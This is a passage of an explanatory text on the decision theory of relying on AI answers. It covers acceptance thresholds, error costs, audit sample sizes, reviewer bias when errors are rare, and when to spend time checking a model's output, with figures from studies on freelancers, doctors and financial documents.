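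### Being seen to rely on AI

Blame for overruling an AI makes people more likely to accept its answers, but worry about looking dependent on it makes them less likely to. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested the effect of this worry by hiring 450 American freelancers on Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. Workers first chose a category, then saw the AI's choice and could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would be invited to repeat it for $20, based partly on a score from a human resources specialist.

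The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for two-thirds of them, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to pick the people likely to be most accurate at the same task with the same AI, so they had no official reason to avoid switching.

Almog derives a cutoff for a worker who wants the highest score. Let *q* be the worker's confidence in their own answer and κ the chance that the AI is right. Switching raises expected accuracy by κ − *q*, so a worker judged on accuracy alone should switch whenever *q* is below κ. If the evaluator also marks down each switch by as much as a loss of λ in accuracy, switching pays only when

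$$q < \kappa - \lambda$$

When *q* is between κ − λ and κ, the worker knowingly ignores the better answer.

Workers whose reliance on the AI was private switched to its answer in 64% of disagreements. Workers whose reliance was visible switched 8 percentage points less often, and their final accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1% in the private group. The visible group spent about two seconds longer on their first answers but did not get more of them right, and they were no better at choosing when to switch. When Almog randomly undid 14% of the switches in the private group's results, the AI's contribution to accuracy fell to almost exactly the visible group's level.

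Image concerns explain only part of the lost accuracy. Workers would have reached 85% accuracy by accepting every recommendation, but those with privacy scored almost six points lower. Being watched lowered accuracy by another 2.7 points.

The workers had reason to worry. Almog later asked some of them to score other workers' profiles, with a bonus that depended on their eventual partner's accuracy. These scorers added one point for each percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of reliance on the AI. If λ were 0.36 and κ were 0.85, a worker should keep their own answer whenever they are more than 49% sure of it. Reassuring the specialist about the workers' track record, and telling the workers this had been done, made no difference to how often the workers switched.

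### A reviewer who would rather the AI be wrong

Lagziel and Tsodikovich (2024), in *Working with AI*, model a decision-maker who wants to be right but also prefers the AI to be wrong. If the decision-maker is right, the AI's mistake shows their superior judgment, and if they are wrong, the AI shares the blame.

When there are only two possible answers, a person who wrongly rejects the AI's answer is wrong alone when both could have been right. The difference between those two outcomes is *r*. A person who wrongly accepts the AI's answer is wrong along with it when they could have been right alone, and the difference between those outcomes is *a*. If the two motives are equally strong, *a* equals *r* and the threshold stays at 50%. Otherwise the threshold moves, and a better AI can then lead to worse decisions.

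Suppose 40% of patients have a disease, and a doctor working without help is right 80% of the time. The doctor dreads being wrong alone so much that *r* is twice *a*, which puts the threshold at 33%. If the AI is slightly less than 75% accurate and reports disease where the doctor sees none, it has just under a one-in-three chance of being right. The doctor rejects its answer in those cases, and 81% of the final decisions are correct. If the AI becomes slightly more than 75% accurate, that chance passes the threshold and the doctor starts to follow the AI every time. Correct decisions drop to 75%, and they return to 81% only if the AI itself becomes 81% accurate.

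Conversely, a doctor who mainly wants to outshine the AI can start ignoring useful advice after a small improvement in their own skill. Real doctors would not all change their behavior at the same point, so the drop in a hospital would be more gradual than in the model. Lagziel and Tsodikovich suggest adjusting liability for errors or rewards for correct decisions, which would bring the doctor's *a* and *r* closer to the costs the hospital cares about.

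### Is choosing a threshold a value judgment?

To correct a reviewer's private costs, someone has to decide what the costs ought to be. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that even pure science can't avoid value judgments like this. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so accepting one, whether about a drug or belt buckles, means judging that the remaining risk of a mistake is tolerable. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk.

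Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid judging evidence by reporting only how probable a hypothesis is and leaving the decision to others. He reasoned that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability, and so has already judged some evidence to be good enough.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, defended the reply that scientists should supply probabilities rather than accept hypotheses. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A physician inoculating children needs to be surer that it is safe than a veterinarian inoculating pet monkeys. No single verdict on the vaccine suits both, and the physician's stricter standard would be wrong for the veterinarian. If the scientist supplies only a probability, each can decide how sure they need to be, given the harm a mistake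 would do. Jeffrey held that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for this view and conceded that they might be fatal.

For someone deciding whether to accept an AI answer, the two positions differ less than they seem to. The physician still has to decide whether to inoculate the child, and Jeffrey agrees that this decision depends on the costs of a mistake. His argument is about who should weigh those costs, and it is a good reason for an AI system to show users a probability instead of hiding every answer below one fixed threshold.

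Rudner's objection still partly holds, because people make judgments while producing the probability. Kaivanto and Steel cite the philosopher Heather Douglas, who extended the argument to steps such as recording an ambiguous tissue sample as malignant. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele concludes that science advisers must make value judgments even under more general assumptions about how they report results. The same problem arises when people judge AI systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a test of how well algorithms can predict people's life outcomes. Wrongly concluding that they predict badly could make social policy less effective, while wrongly concluding that they predict well could waste public money on algorithms that fail the people they should help.

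Kaivanto and Steel assume that values should affect the threshold, but their use of signal detection theory resolves some narrower disputes. For example, philosophers disagree about whether to count only the harms of being wrong or also the benefits of being right. Because *a* and *r* are differences between outcomes, they already include any benefit that someone misses by being wrong.

Better evidence weakens the influence of values on the best criterion but does not remove it. Under the formula for that criterion, doubling the cost ratio moves it by ln 2/*d′*, which is 0.69 standard deviations at a sensitivity of 1 and 0.23 at a sensitivity of 3.

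The theory provides no way to decide whose costs to use. The 400-to-1 cost ratio for tuberculosis in the previous section came from asking physicians about the value of a correct diagnosis to the patient and to society, but also to their own self-esteem, reputation and fee. A hospital that adopted the ratio would be counting all of these interests. Kaivanto and Steel suggest working backwards from a threshold to see whether it suits the patient, doctor, hospital or insurer.

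### One wrong answer, many users

So far, we have treated the harm from each mistake separately, but many people may ask an AI the same question and get the same wrong answer. Suppose 1,000 people each accept an answer that is 99% likely to be right. If the answers are unrelated, about ten people will be wrong. If they all accept the same answer, there is a 99% chance that nobody is wrong and a 1% chance that everybody is. On average, ten people are wrong in either case. If the harms add up, *a* and *r* both grow a thousandfold, so the threshold stays the same.

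Harm can grow faster than the number of people affected. A hospital may be able to treat ten patients who took the wrong dose but not 1,000 on the same day. In the example with a threshold of 79%, suppose a mistake shared by everyone does three times as much harm to each person, or 300. People who redo the work separately make scattered mistakes, which still count as 100 each. Then *r* is still 15, but *a* rises to 255 and the threshold to 94%.

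Someone deciding alone has no reason to adopt this higher threshold, because their own decision to accept an answer barely changes how crowded the hospital gets, and most of the extra harm falls on other people. Whoever is responsible for the whole group has to set the stricter rule.

Sharing the fallback also changes the threshold. If one redone answer serves all 1,000 people, each person's share of the work is tiny, so *k* is near zero and the threshold is *h*₀/(1 − *h*₁ + *h*₀), or 86%. It stays at 86% even if shared mistakes do triple the harm, because everyone would share a mistake in the redone answer too.

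### Losses too large to recover from

Jeffrey observes that an even-money bet on something 80% likely is a good one at $1 but a bad one at $1,000 for a person of moderate means. Losing $1,000 hurts that person more than a thousand times as much as losing $1. When a loss is large compared with what someone has, *a* and *r* must measure how much the loss hurts.

Suppose a firm has $100,000. Redoing an answer costs $1,000 and always works, while using a wrong one costs $90,000. In dollars, *a* is $89,000 and *r* is $1,000, so the threshold is 98.9%. But if each halving of wealth hurts equally, as is commonly assumed, wealth should be measured by its logarithm. Then *a* = ln(99,000/10,000) = 2.29 and *r* = ln(100,000/99,000) = 0.01. The threshold rises to 99.6%, and the tolerable chance of error falls from 1.1% to 0.4%. With this measure, the threshold approaches 100% as the possible loss approaches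 the firm's whole wealth.

Repetition makes small chances of ruin much more serious. A firm that accepts 100 unrelated answers, each with a 1% chance of bankrupting it, has a 63% chance of going bankrupt.

A catastrophic *H* calls for near-certainty only if the fallback is safe. Suppose the redone answer could cause the same catastrophe, with *h*₁ = 0.9 and *h*₀ = 0.6 as before. The cost of the work is negligible next to *H*, so the threshold is again about 86%. If the AI's answer is 90% likely to be right, accepting it carries a 10% chance of disaster and redoing it carries a 13% chance, so requiring 99% certainty would lead to the more dangerous choice.

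Rudner's example of a possible catastrophe did have a safe fallback. Before the first atomic explosion, the Manhattan Project scientists had to accept that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. They could avoid that risk by not detonating the bomb. Rudner wondered how high a probability of safety they had required, and whether they had consciously considered the problem in that form.

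Jeffrey also discusses the minimax rule, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He calls it "an unprofitable extreme of caution" as a general policy, but accepts that it is sometimes appropriate and says we lack an account of when. Based on the fallback formulas, one such case seems to be when accepting could be ruinous and rejecting is safe and loses little.

A less extreme precaution is to allow for error in the estimated probability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that AI developers may compare either their average estimate of a risk or the upper end of its confidence interval with their limit. Suppose the firm with $100,000 estimates a 0.3% chance of error, with an interval reaching 1%. The average is within its tolerance of 0.4%, but the upper end is not. For losses the firm can survive, using the upper end would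 reject too many good answers, and the firm can correct a poor estimate as mistakes come in. It can't do that if the first mistake bankrupts it, so using the upper end makes sense here.

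## How does the AI's error rate change the rule?

The acceptance threshold depends only on the costs, but the AI's error rate changes how much evidence a person needs to reach it. For the reviewer with 1,000 answers, a sensitivity of 1.5 and a cost ratio of 9, the best criterion was 0 when 90% of the answers were right, and the reviewer accepted 23 of the 100 wrong ones. If the AI improves until 99% are right, the best criterion falls to −1.6. The reviewer would then accept eight of the ten wrong answers, because a stricter criterion would reject too many of the 990 right ones.

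A reviewer who is mistaken about the error rate will put the line in the wrong place. This table gives the total cost when the reviewer picks the best criterion for the rate they believe in:

| | Reviewer believes 90% are right | Reviewer believes 99% are right |
|---|---|---|
| **90% are right** | 408 | 730 |
| **99% are right** | 245 | 82 |

Overestimating the AI's accuracy adds 322 to the cost, and underestimating it adds 163. A reviewer who underestimates it would do better to accept every answer unread, at a cost of 90.

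### Which answers to count

A benchmark score averages over the benchmark's questions, but a reviewer needs the error rate for the kind of question they are reviewing. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, ran four AI models on six document tasks that financial firms do every day and scored 5,093 pieces of output.

| Task | Share right |
|---|---|
| Extracting fixed fields from fund documents | 100% |
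| Screening names against a list | 98% |
| Summarizing a long filing | 96% |
| Classifying clients under financial regulations | 89% |
| Comparing several filings | 88% |
| Reconciling a balance with a list of transactions | 80% |

The summaries and comparisons used real filings. The other four tasks used synthetic documents, which are tidier than real ones, so Ahuja expects lower accuracy in practice.

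One model got 93% right overall but only 32% on reconciliation. With a cost ratio of 9, the threshold is 90%, so someone who knew only the overall score would accept the model's reconciliations, and about two-thirds of them would be wrong. Other work with financial filings is much safer. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) found no errors in 140 short briefs with figures from companies' quarterly reports, all drafted by Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model.

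The error rate also depends on which answers reach the reviewer. Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time, and the reviewer uses its stated confidence to skip half of its answers. If only 1% of the skipped answers are wrong, 9% of the rest are. Ahuja found that asking models to cite sources and state their confidence let a reviewer skip about half of the output. But on summaries of real filings, the models' stated confidence had almost no relation to whether they were right.

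Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can require different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a pair whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's.

### When the reviewer already has an answer

A person who has worked out their own answer has a decision to make only when the AI disagrees. If the AI's accuracy is *p*A and the person's is *p*H, and their errors are unrelated, the AI alone is right with probability *p*A(1 − *p*H), and the person alone is right with probability *p*H(1 − *p*A). On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the chance that it is the AI is

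$$\frac{p_A(1-p_H)}{p_A(1-p_H) + p_H(1-p_A)}$$

With *p*A = 0.9 and *p*H = 0.8, this is 0.18/0.26, or 69%. Swapping the two accuracies gives 31%. The formula is easier to remember in odds form, as the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's. In the first example, that is 9 to 1 divided by 4 to 1, or 2.25 to 1.

The same division works for a single case. If this person is 95% sure of an answer and their confidence is well calibrated, their odds are 19 to 1, and the AI has only a 32% chance of being right. This assumes the AI is no more accurate than usual on cases the person finds easy.

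With more than two possible answers, the AI and the person can disagree and both be wrong. If they never give the same wrong answer, the AI is right in 0.18/0.28, or 64%, of disagreements.

People and AI systems often find the same cases hard, so their errors are rarely unrelated. Let *s* be the share of cases that both get wrong. On a yes-or-no question, the chance that the AI is right in a disagreement becomes

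$$\frac{1-p_H-s}{(1-p_H-s) + (1-p_A-s)}$$

| Both wrong (*s*) | AI right when they disagree | Both wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (unrelated errors) | 69% | 3% |
| 5% | 75% | 6% |
| 8% | 86% | 9% |
| 10% | 100% | 11% |

In the last row, the AI errs only where the person also errs, so it is right whenever they disagree. If the AI were the less accurate of the two, shared errors would instead push its 31% chance of being right in a disagreement toward zero. In both cases, shared errors make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

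*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI. It separates the accuracy people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely from the accuracy they lose by following it the right number of times but in the wrong cases. Telling people the AI's tested accuracy may help them decide how often to follow it, but does not show them in which cases to do so.

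A formula from Berger and colleagues shows how much that choice matters. In the example with unrelated errors, the AI and the person are both right 72% of the time. Suppose the person follows the AI in 70% of the disagreements where it is right and in 40% of those where it is wrong. Correctly following the AI adds 12.6 percentage points and correctly rejecting it adds 4.8, for a final accuracy of 89.4%. The person can tell good advice from bad, yet would have reached 90% by always following the AI.

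### Estimating the rate

The most direct way to learn the error rate is to audit a random sample of answers. The auditor should work out each answer from the sources without seeing what the AI wrote or what the reviewer decided. The sample should come from all answers, since those a reviewer has accepted are more likely to be right.

Suppose every audited answer turns out to be right. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of *n* clean audits in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that the audits leave plausible:

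$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 audits find no errors, a person can be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below about 1%, because an AI with a higher rate would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, since the bound is about 3 divided by the number of audits. A single error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

How many audits a person needs depends on the costs. They can accept a given kind of answer unread only if its error rate is below *r*/(*a* + *r*).

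| Cost ratio *a*/*r* | Highest tolerable error rate | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 29 |
| 30 | 3.2% | 92 |
| 99 | 1% | 299 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers are conservative because the true error rate is probably well below the bound. If mistakes are easy to recover from, a person could reasonably act on fewer audits.

The rule also assumes that the audited answers are unrelated. Applied to Lijo's 140 clean briefs, it puts the error rate below about 2.1%, but Lijo points out that the briefs came from only 20 sets of filings. If briefs from the same set are always right or wrong together, the 140 count as only 20, and the bound rises to 14%.

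Auditors make mistakes too. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts could see the AI's output, and they caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct outputs. If an auditor catches only 44% of errors, 300 audits that find no errors support an error rate below 2.3%, not below 1%. The answer key can also be wrong. In Ahuja's study, an error in the key made two models' correct answers count as wrong, while a third model looked perfect because it had made the same error.

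A reviewer who accepts every answer learns about the error rate only from errors that are discovered later. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking a system's work at first and then stopping "once I know it is doing a good job." After that, this person could easily count every unchecked answer as another success. A reviewer who redoes only the rejected answers learns how many of those were wrong, but not how many wrong answers they accepted.

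An estimate of the error rate becomes unreliable when the model or the task changes, because the audited answers are no longer a sample of the ones the person is deciding on. A provider may update the model, or users who have come to trust the model may start asking harder questions. The only remedy is to keep auditing. If a team audits a random 50 of its 1,000 answers each week and the error rate jumps to 5%, the first week's audit has a 92% chance of including at least one wrong answer.

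### When errors become rare

As AI improves, wrong answers become rarer, and people often miss rare things, a tendency psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images somewhat like airport baggage scans. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did, according to *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007). The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

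For someone reviewing AI answers, the target is a wrong answer and a miss is a false acceptance. Reviewers could miss more wrong answers when errors are rare because they become readier to accept answers (a shift in criterion), because they become worse at telling wrong answers from right ones (lower sensitivity), or both. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers became much more reluctant to report one, with a standardized difference of 1.8, but their sensitivity did not change significantly (0.13). Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts in criterion, so 1.8 may be an overestimate.

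Some of this shift is rational, since the best criterion also moves when targets become rare. We can roughly calculate how much from Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, in which ten young adults looked for tools among other objects. They missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays contained one and 31% when 2% did, while their false alarm rate fell from 0.7% to 0.06%. By the standard formulas, their sensitivity was 3.7 in both conditions. If we treat reporting no tool as accepting the display, their criterion fell from −0.6 to −1.4.

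| | Misses when 50% of displays have a tool | Misses when 2% do |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 10% | 31% |
| Best if both mistakes cost the same | 3% | 21% |
| Best if a miss costs nine times as much | 1% | 8% |

Misses rose by 21 percentage points, compared with the 18 expected of ideal searchers trying only to minimize mistakes. By this measure, most of the rise was rational and none of it came from lost sensitivity. But the searchers missed too many tools at both rates, and far too many if a miss was the worse mistake, as their instructions implied. These figures are approximate because the sensitivity at 2% is estimated from only about six false alarms.

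Even though their sensitivity was unchanged, the searchers may not have chosen to miss so many tools. When another ten participants could press a key to reverse their previous response, their misses at 2% prevalence fell from 27% to 10%, with almost no false alarms. They had noticed many of the tools but had already responded. Fleck and Mitroff doubt that haste explains misses in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on each scan. Letting people undo a decision may therefore help most when they review AI answers quickly.

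Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more when searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks do the opposite and broaden a category as its members become rare. A reviewer without feedback might therefore begin to see errors in correct answers, though Caruso and colleagues note that this reversal has not appeared reliably in visual search.

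Adding more reviewers does not help if they all share the same bias. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analyzed data from students who classified images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. They also ran an experiment on a medical labeling platform where 20% of the unlabeled cells were cancerous. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when 50% of the images used for feedback were cancerous, rather than 20%. A manager may therefore make a reviewer more reluctant to accept AI answers by mixing known wrong answers into the reviewer's queue and revealing them afterwards.

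Experiments with computer aids give less direct evidence about rare AI errors. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) had people search mammograms using software that marked suspicious areas. With this help, people looking for a range of targets showed no prevalence effect, but they were more likely to misidentify a mass that the software had not marked. The experiment concerned how rare cancer was, not how rare the software's mistakes were.

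Dissanayake and colleagues also gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects overall. They fixed 12 of 24 when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. A recent error may make people more careful for a short time. However, the numbers are small, and across all later tasks, participants did about as well on hidden defects after a visible failure as before it. The researchers also did not vary how often the agent was wrong, which would be necessary to test the prevalence effect.

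Lijo varied the stated error rate, but with an AI model as the reviewer. When 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure but the reviewer had been told 3%, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. It let none through when told the true rate. The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed one, so all of its misses came from checking less.

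## When is it worth checking before deciding?

A person who is unsure about an AI answer can often check it before deciding whether to accept it. The programmer can test a patch thoroughly, and the lawyer can look up the case. But checking takes time, and losing that time can be worse than making the mistake.

### Two thresholds instead of one

Suppose a check costs *k* and always reveals whether the answer is right. (In the fallback formulas, *k* meant the cost of redoing the work.) The person then accepts the answer if it is right and rejects it if it is wrong, so *k* is the only cost.

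| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accept unchecked | (1 − *p*)*a* |
| Reject unchecked | *pr* |
| Check first | *k* |

Checking is better than accepting when *k* is less than (1 − *p*)*a*, and better than rejecting when *k* is less than *pr*. The person should therefore check when

$$\frac{k}{r} < p < 1 - \frac{k}{a}$$

For the programmer, *a* is 9 hours and *r* is 1 hour. If a thorough test takes 18 minutes, *k* is 0.3 hours. The programmer should discard a patch untested if it is less than 30% likely to be right, merge it untested if it is more than 97% likely to be right, and test everything in between. If a patch is 90% likely to be right, the programmer loses 0.9 hours on average by merging or discarding it untested, while testing it takes only 0.3 hours.

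As checks get more expensive, this range shrinks from both ends. It disappears when *k*/*r* equals 1 − *k*/*a*, which happens at

$$k = \frac{ar}{a + r}$$

| Time per test | *k* | Test when the patch is this likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 0.1 | 10% to 99% |
| 18 minutes | 0.3 | 30% to 97% |
| 36 minutes | 0.6 | 60% to 93% |
| 54 minutes | 0.9 | never worthwhile (breaks even at 90%) |

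When the test takes 54 minutes, both thresholds equal the single threshold *p\**. A longer test is never worth running, however unsure the programmer is.

Low-cost checks greatly reduce the total cost for the reviewer with 1,000 answers. With the same costs for mistakes and no checks, the total is 408. If each check costs 0.3, the reviewer should check 542 answers, accept about 446 of the rest and reject about 12. This leaves two false rejections and six false acceptances, and the total cost, including the checks, falls to 222. Checking all 1,000 answers would cost 300.

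In medicine, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* named the lower limit the "testing" threshold and the upper one the "test-treatment" threshold.

### When checks are scarce or unreliable

Checking an answer can lose a person more than the time it takes, because someone with limited time has to skip another check. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) derives the same two thresholds for people reading research papers, where *p* is the author's reputation for being right. If AI reduces the effort of writing papers but readers have no more time, each check displaces a more valuable one. The range of reputations worth checking shrinks until readers ignore little-known authors and trust famous ones without checking either. Kuhle proves that the range widens again only if the time needed for a check falls proportionally faster than the effort of writing.

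Suppose the reviewer with 1,000 answers has time for only 200 checks. The best answers to check are those between 76% and 92% likely to be right. The reviewer should act as if a check took about 46 minutes, even though it takes 18.

Most checks also make mistakes. In the earlier example, 80% of right patches and 20% of wrong ones pass the test, so a pass multiplies the odds that a patch is right by 4 (the likelihood ratio), and a failure divides them by 4. The programmer needs odds of at least 9 to 1 to merge a patch, so the result can change the decision only if the odds beforehand are between 9/4 and 36 (a probability between 69% and 97%). Outside this range, even a test that took no time would be useless, because the programmer would make the same decision whatever the result. If the test takes 18 minutes, the range narrows to between 81% and 93%. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical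 decision-making for TB* describes the same adjustment for tuberculosis, where doctors often have only an imperfect test.

### Cheap checks that decide when to use expensive ones

A second AI model can score an answer at little cost, while a person who goes through it line by line takes much longer but can settle the matter. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, call these weak and strong verification and ask when a system should act on the weak score alone. They judge a policy by three measures:

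- the share of wrong answers it accepts without a strong check
- the share of right answers it rejects without a strong check
- how often it uses the strong check

They prove that if the weak score is calibrated, no policy does better than the best one with two thresholds. It rejects answers with low scores, accepts answers with high scores and sends the rest to the strong check. Written with *a*, *r* and *k* in place of their weights, the lowest possible average cost per answer is

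$$E\left[\min\{k,\; a(1 - W),\; rW\}\right]$$

Here *W* is the weak score and *E* is the average over all answers. Each answer gets whichever of the three options has the lowest cost at its score.

The formula shows why calibration alone isn't enough. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a weak check that scores every answer at 90% is perfectly calibrated but useless. With the programmer's costs and an 18-minute strong check, the best policy is still to check everything, which takes 0.3 hours per answer. Now suppose the weak check accurately scores half of the answers at 99% and the other half at 81%. The programmer can accept the first half unchecked, losing an average of 0.09 hours per answer to mistakes, and check the rest. The overall average falls to 0.195 hours per answer. Scores closer to 0 or 1, a property Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness, let the programmer decide more cases without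 a strong check.

A sharp score that is badly calibrated can be worse than no score. If the weak check gives 99% to answers that are right only 90% of the time, the programmer accepts them unchecked and loses 0.9 hours on each, on average, which is three times as long as checking would take.

Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, does not require the weak score to be calibrated. The user caps the two error rates, and the algorithm adjusts its thresholds after each strong check. If the check shows that an answer is wrong, the algorithm raises the acceptance threshold if the answer scored above it and lowers the threshold slightly if the answer scored below. It adjusts the rejection threshold in a similar way, using right answers. It also sends a small random share of its confident decisions to the strong check, because mistakes among them would otherwise go undetected.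 They prove that, for any sequence of questions, the error rates will with high probability exceed the caps by at most a margin that shrinks as answers accumulate.

They tested the algorithm on an AI model that filled in Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time:

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Weak score only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Both errors capped at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
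| Both errors capped at 3% | 42.7% | 2.14 |
| Both errors capped at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Strong check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |

The first 1.24 checks per puzzle raised the success rate by more than five percentage points, while the last 2.45 raised it by about one. On the hardest mathematics problems tested, the weak scores were less decisive and the algorithm saved fewer checks. It reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, while checking every answer took 2.8 and reached 63.5%.

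The caps hold only on average over all questions, because the thresholds apply to the weak score and don't account for what the question is about. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) partly addresses this by letting the system choose among several weak checks, each with its own pair of thresholds. The system learns which weak check to use from the results of the strong checks. On mathematical, logical and factual questions, it was cheaper and more accurate than the original algorithm with either of two weak checks alone.

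### How long to check

The calculations so far treat a check as something a person either does or skips, but someone reading a long draft can check it for two minutes or for twenty. Lijo models checking as a search. If the draft contains an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of still having missed it after *V* minutes is

$$e^{-V/\kappa}$$

Repairing an error takes *R* minutes, and using a draft with an undiscovered error costs *H* minutes later on. (Lijo writes this cost as *c*, the symbol used here for the criterion.) Finding an error therefore saves *H* − *R*. If a share *q* of drafts contain an error, the chance of finding one in the first minute is about *q*/κ, so starting to check is worthwhile only when

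$$q > q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{H - R}$$

This has the same form as *k*/*a*, the highest chance of error at which a person should accept an answer without checking it. There is no lower threshold, because the person repairs wrong drafts and never rejects correct ones.

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes κ = 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. The threshold *q*† is then 5/590, or 0.85%. If the AI's error rate *q* is higher than this, the person should keep checking until the chance of an error getting through falls to 0.85%. The checking takes κ ln(*q*/*q*†) minutes.

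| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts with an error after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | none | 0.1% |

A better AI therefore saves time before it reduces the errors that remain after checking. When its error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the person saves 11.5 minutes per draft but leaves just as many errors in. Remaining errors become rarer only once the AI is good enough to use without checking. Until then, making errors easier to find improves quality more than making the AI more accurate. If links to sources halved the average search time, *q*† would also halve, to 0.42%.

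The exact pattern depends on Lijo's assumptions. In the basic model, the person decides in advance how long to check. If they stop at the first error instead, slightly more errors remain with a better AI: 0.84% of drafts still contain an error when the AI is wrong 2% of the time, and 0.60% when it is wrong 30% of the time. The logarithmic formula for checking time no longer holds if the chance of finding an error follows a different curve over time.

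Lijo also proposes a way to judge whether an AI tool that saves time but lets more errors through is worth using. The break-even defect cost is the time saved per task divided by the number of extra errors per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and adds three errors per 100 tasks, the break-even defect cost is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes, so the tool is worth using if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

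Lijo calculated the break-even defect cost for an experiment in which management consultants did a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. The break-even defect cost was about 47 minutes, so using GPT-4 saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than that to correct.

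### Distrust that leads to checking or rejection

In Lijo's model, a person who underestimates the AI's error rate by a factor of *m* loses κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes per draft. Someone who underestimates the rate tenfold loses 6.7κ minutes, while someone who overestimates it tenfold (*m* = 0.1) loses only 1.4κ.

| True error rate | Believed error rate | Checking time | Errors that get through | Loss per draft |
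|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 6.3 minutes instead of 17.8 | 8.5% instead of 0.85% | 33.5 minutes |
| 3% | 30% | 17.8 minutes instead of 6.3 | 0.085% instead of 0.85% | 7.0 minutes |

The person who trusts the AI too much saves 11.5 minutes of checking but loses 45 minutes to extra errors. The person who trusts it too little spends an extra 11.5 minutes checking and saves 4.5 minutes by catching more errors. The loss from trusting too much assumes the person still does some checking, and it is somewhat smaller if they stop altogether.

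Lijo concludes that if people are going to misjudge an AI, they should trust it too little rather than too much. This follows only if distrust leads them to check more. In Lijo's model, a distrustful person can waste time reading a draft but can't throw away a good one.

Suppose a patch is 98% likely to be right, but the programmer thinks it is only 80% likely. Merging it would lose them 11 minutes on average. If they run the test, which takes 18 minutes, they lose 7 minutes more than if they had merged the patch. If they can't test it or don't think to, they will reject it and write a new one by hand. That loses them 59 minutes on average, 48 more than merging. More generally, an unnecessary check wastes at most *k*, while an unnecessary rejection can waste almost *r*.

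Checking can also correct unwarranted distrust. A programmer who tests many patches will see that nearly all of them pass, but one who discards them untested will not learn this. The downside of advising people to be more skeptical can therefore be small or large, depending on whether they respond by checking answers or by rejecting them.

The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, could look up each of the nine figures in a financial brief. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When Lijo told it the true error rate, it checked no figures in about three-quarters of its reviews at 2%, and checked all nine in every review at 10% and above. It seldom checked only some of the figures, although a single lookup caught about a third of the errors.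 This differs from the model, in which checking time rises gradually with the error rate.

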